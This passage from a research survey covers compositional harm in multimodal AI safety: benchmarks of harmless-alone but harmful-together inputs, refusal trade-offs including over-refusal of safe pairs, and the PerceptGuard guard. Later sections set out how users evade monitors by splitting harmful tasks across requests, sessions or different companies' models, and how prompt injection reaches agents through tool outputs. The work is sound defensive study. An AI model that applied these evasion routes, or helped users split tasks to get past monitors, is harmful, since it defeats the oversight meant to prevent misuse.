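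The two tasks also differ in what a model must carry from one step to the next. Once the model has the name Martin Scorsese, it no longer needs the film. But to judge an image and text together, it has to keep track of what each contains, because the pair can be harmful even if the model judged each part safe.

This may be why asking for intermediate verdicts helped only some models. When Palaskar and colleagues told models to assess the image, then the text, then the combination, GPT-4o's F1 score on the three labels rose from 46 to 54, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B's rose from 42 to 51. The scores of three stronger models changed by about a point.

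A correct answer does not prove that a model combined the parts step by step. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer in the middle layers of a small Llama 3 model. On some tasks, it appeared clearly before the final answer. On others, such as giving the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of it even when the final answer was right.

### Refusing more or refusing better

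An assistant has to label a pair correctly and then act on that judgement. Palaskar and colleagues measured how often two models refused VLSU's pairs, first with instructions that stressed avoiding harm and then with instructions that stressed helpfulness.

| Model | Instruction | Safe pairs refused | Borderline pairs refused | Unsafe pairs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Avoid harm | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
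| Gemini 1.5 | Be helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Avoid harm | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Be helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

Depending on the instruction, Gemini either blocked most borderline pairs or answered nearly half of the unsafe ones. The separation d′ between safe and unsafe pairs, calculated from these refusal rates as before, was 1.7 with the first instruction and 1.8 with the second. The instruction changed how readily Gemini refused but had little effect on how well it distinguished safe pairs from unsafe ones.

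Palaskar and colleagues interpret both models' results as a shift of this kind, but Qwen's don't fit. When told to be helpful, Qwen refused more safe pairs and fewer unsafe ones, and the separation fell from 1.7 to 0.9. These rates cover all of VLSU's patterns, so they don't show how either model handled pairs with two safe parts.

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests systems on sets of pictures that are harmless individually, and finds a similar trade-off. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 94 percent of the unsafe sets but also 33 percent of the safe ones. Qwen3-VL 8B flagged 45 percent of the unsafe sets and 4 percent of the safe ones. Three commercial moderation services flagged only 10 to 22 percent of the unsafe sets.

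Training on suitable pairs can help. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 1,400 examples, half of them harmless questions about the same pictures. The model's rate of safe replies to new requests of this kind rose from 26 to 70 percent, but its refusal rate on a separate harmless set also rose, from 0.2 to 7 percent. The first view can therefore explain part of the problem, since examples of harmful combinations are rare in ordinary safety data.

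### Text, images, sound and video together

Some systems that generate video with sound accept text, images, recordings and video clips in the same request. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark of 11,024 harmful requests for these systems, covering all 11 ways of combining two or more of these inputs. In 1,450 requests every input is harmless by itself, in 2,350 every input is harmful, and the other 7,224 mix harmful and harmless inputs.

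Guard models can miss harm in a single part of a request when the other parts are harmless. Jiang and colleagues took 100 harmful inputs and added one, two and three harmless ones to each. The share of requests that Qwen3-Omni flagged fell from 79 to 70 to 60 percent, and the share that GuardReasoner-Omni flagged fell from 73 to 59 to 56 percent. Judging each request by its most harmful part would have prevented this decline, but it would miss harm that comes only from the combination.

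Jiang and colleagues trained a guard of their own, PerceptGuard, to handle both cases. It gives each request a risk score r between 0 and 1, and training penalizes it for breaking three conditions:

- r(whole) ≥ highest r(part) + 0.2, if harmless parts make a harmful whole;
- r(whole) ≥ r(harmful part) − 0.05, if one part is harmful;
- r(whole) ≤ highest r(part) + 0.05, if the parts and the whole are harmless.

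The penalties raised the share of harmful requests the model caught from 71 to 76 percent. Training it to explain its verdicts and identify how a request conceals its purpose raised the share to 86 percent.

PerceptGuard also provides a test of compositional generalization that Jiang and colleagues do not discuss. Its training data contained single inputs and text paired with one other input, but no combinations without text or with three or four inputs. The table compares its results on combinations that were in the training data with its results on new ones. The harm gap here is calculated from flags instead of refusals.

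| Inputs | Combination in training? | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image | Yes | 85% | 5% | 80 points |
| Text and sound | Yes | 83% | 7% | 76 points |
| Text and video | Yes | 80% | 16% | 64 points |
| Image and sound | No | 97% | 12% | 85 points |
| Image and video | No | 74% | 12% | 62 points |
| Sound and video | No | 84% | 4% | 80 points |
| Any three | No | 92% | 5% | 87 points |

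Jiang and colleagues' model did about as well on the new combinations of modalities as on the familiar ones. This is encouraging evidence that safety judgements can extend to new combinations, although the base model may already have been trained on them. The harmless requests were also easy, because the researchers made them by deleting the harmful inputs from other requests.

PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 43 percent of 428 harder pairs, in which the image or text may look unsafe but the combination is harmless. Five other guards flagged 56 to 78 percent. PerceptGuard could learn little about such pairs from its training data, in which only 3 of the 5,118 text-and-image requests were harmless.

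Harm from combinations is also hard to measure automatically. Three AI judges, voting by majority, rated 49 percent of the generated clips harmful, while three human experts rated 76 percent harmful. When people inspected the judges' mistakes, they found cases where the judges had missed harm conveyed by sound and picture together.

### Tasks split into several requests

A user can also spread a harmful task over several requests. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a split task as a series of requests that together accomplish a harmful goal, although no single request does. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) contains 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into an average of six parts. It tests each part separately on guard models to check that the part looks harmless alone.

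If all the requests arrive in one conversation, the model has enough information to infer the goal. If it helps with the goal piece by piece but would refuse a direct request for it, its refusal has failed to generalize. But if the user splits the requests across separate sessions or different companies' models, no model has all of them in its context.

Suppose a thousand people ask the same ordinary chemistry question, and one of them wants the answer for a harmful plan. The requests are identical, so no model has a basis for treating one differently, and the harm gap on that question is always zero. Better safety training could not improve it, because the cause is missing information rather than a failure to generalize.

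### Monitors that read the whole sequence

When requests come in one conversation, a separate model can evaluate them together as they accumulate. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed this kind of sequential monitor in 2025. Pramod and colleagues compared such monitors with others on 582 harmful split tasks and 583 harmless ones. An AI agent carried out the tasks with simulated tools.

They also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. The right time, which they call the harm window, runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor and false alarms on at most 10 percent of harmless tasks.

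| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for combined intent | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant extracts from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Monitors did better when they read the whole conversation, but one that saw a single message at a time still caught 78 percent. The agent can see the earlier requests when it writes each message, so a single message can reveal what the requests accomplish together. Many of the tasks were therefore easier to detect by watching the agent than by reading the user's requests one by one.

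Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that were harmless on their own. An early flag could still stop a harmful task, but the conversation may not yet justify it. Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data. When they instead fixed the thresholds in advance, the share of Gemma's flags that fell in the window dropped by about 12 percentage points on average.

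In further tests, the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful, though a company looking for malicious users might want these conversations flagged.

A false-alarm rate of 10 percent would also be a problem in ordinary use. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a monitor with these results would raise about a hundred false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught. The benchmark may also not represent ordinary use well, because one model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated all the tools.

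Monitors can also fail to generalize. Pramod and colleagues tested them on prompt injection, where a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool's output, such as an email. The monitor that judged the combined intent of the conversation had an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance. The monitor that judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.985, probably because a harmful action looks much the same wherever the instruction came from.

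### Requests that no single model sees

A monitor that reads only one model's conversations cannot detect a harmful task split between models, and safety tests of one model at a time cannot measure the risk. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that combinations of models produced harmful material at much higher rates than any of the models alone. They conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to misuse without producing anything malicious.

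David Glukhov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* that filtering text by its meaning has formal limits. Whether a text has a forbidden meaning can be undecidable, which means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. A user can also assemble a forbidden answer from permitted ones. They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem instead of expecting better language models to solve it. Undecidability rules out a perfect filter, but not one that works well on most real requests. The argument about assembling answers is more serious in practice because it applies even to a filter that judges every individual answer correctly.

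A later paper by Glukhov and others, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), proposes limiting how much a series of answers can reveal. It measures how much the answers are expected to tell an adversary about a forbidden question, and requires this amount to stay below a bound over k interactions. In the simplest case, where each answer reveals at most ε and the amounts add up, keeping the total below B requires

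ε ≤ B / k.

If a user asks a hundred questions, each answer could then reveal only a hundredth of the total. A system can enforce such a limit without recognising the user's goal, for instance by adding randomness to its answers, but harmless users would also get less informative answers.

A developer can instead link a user's sessions so that a monitor can read more of the task. This makes it possible to infer some hidden goals, but it also requires closer surveillance of every user. Linking sessions does not help if the user opens a second account that the developer cannot link to the first, or sends the remaining requests to another company's model.
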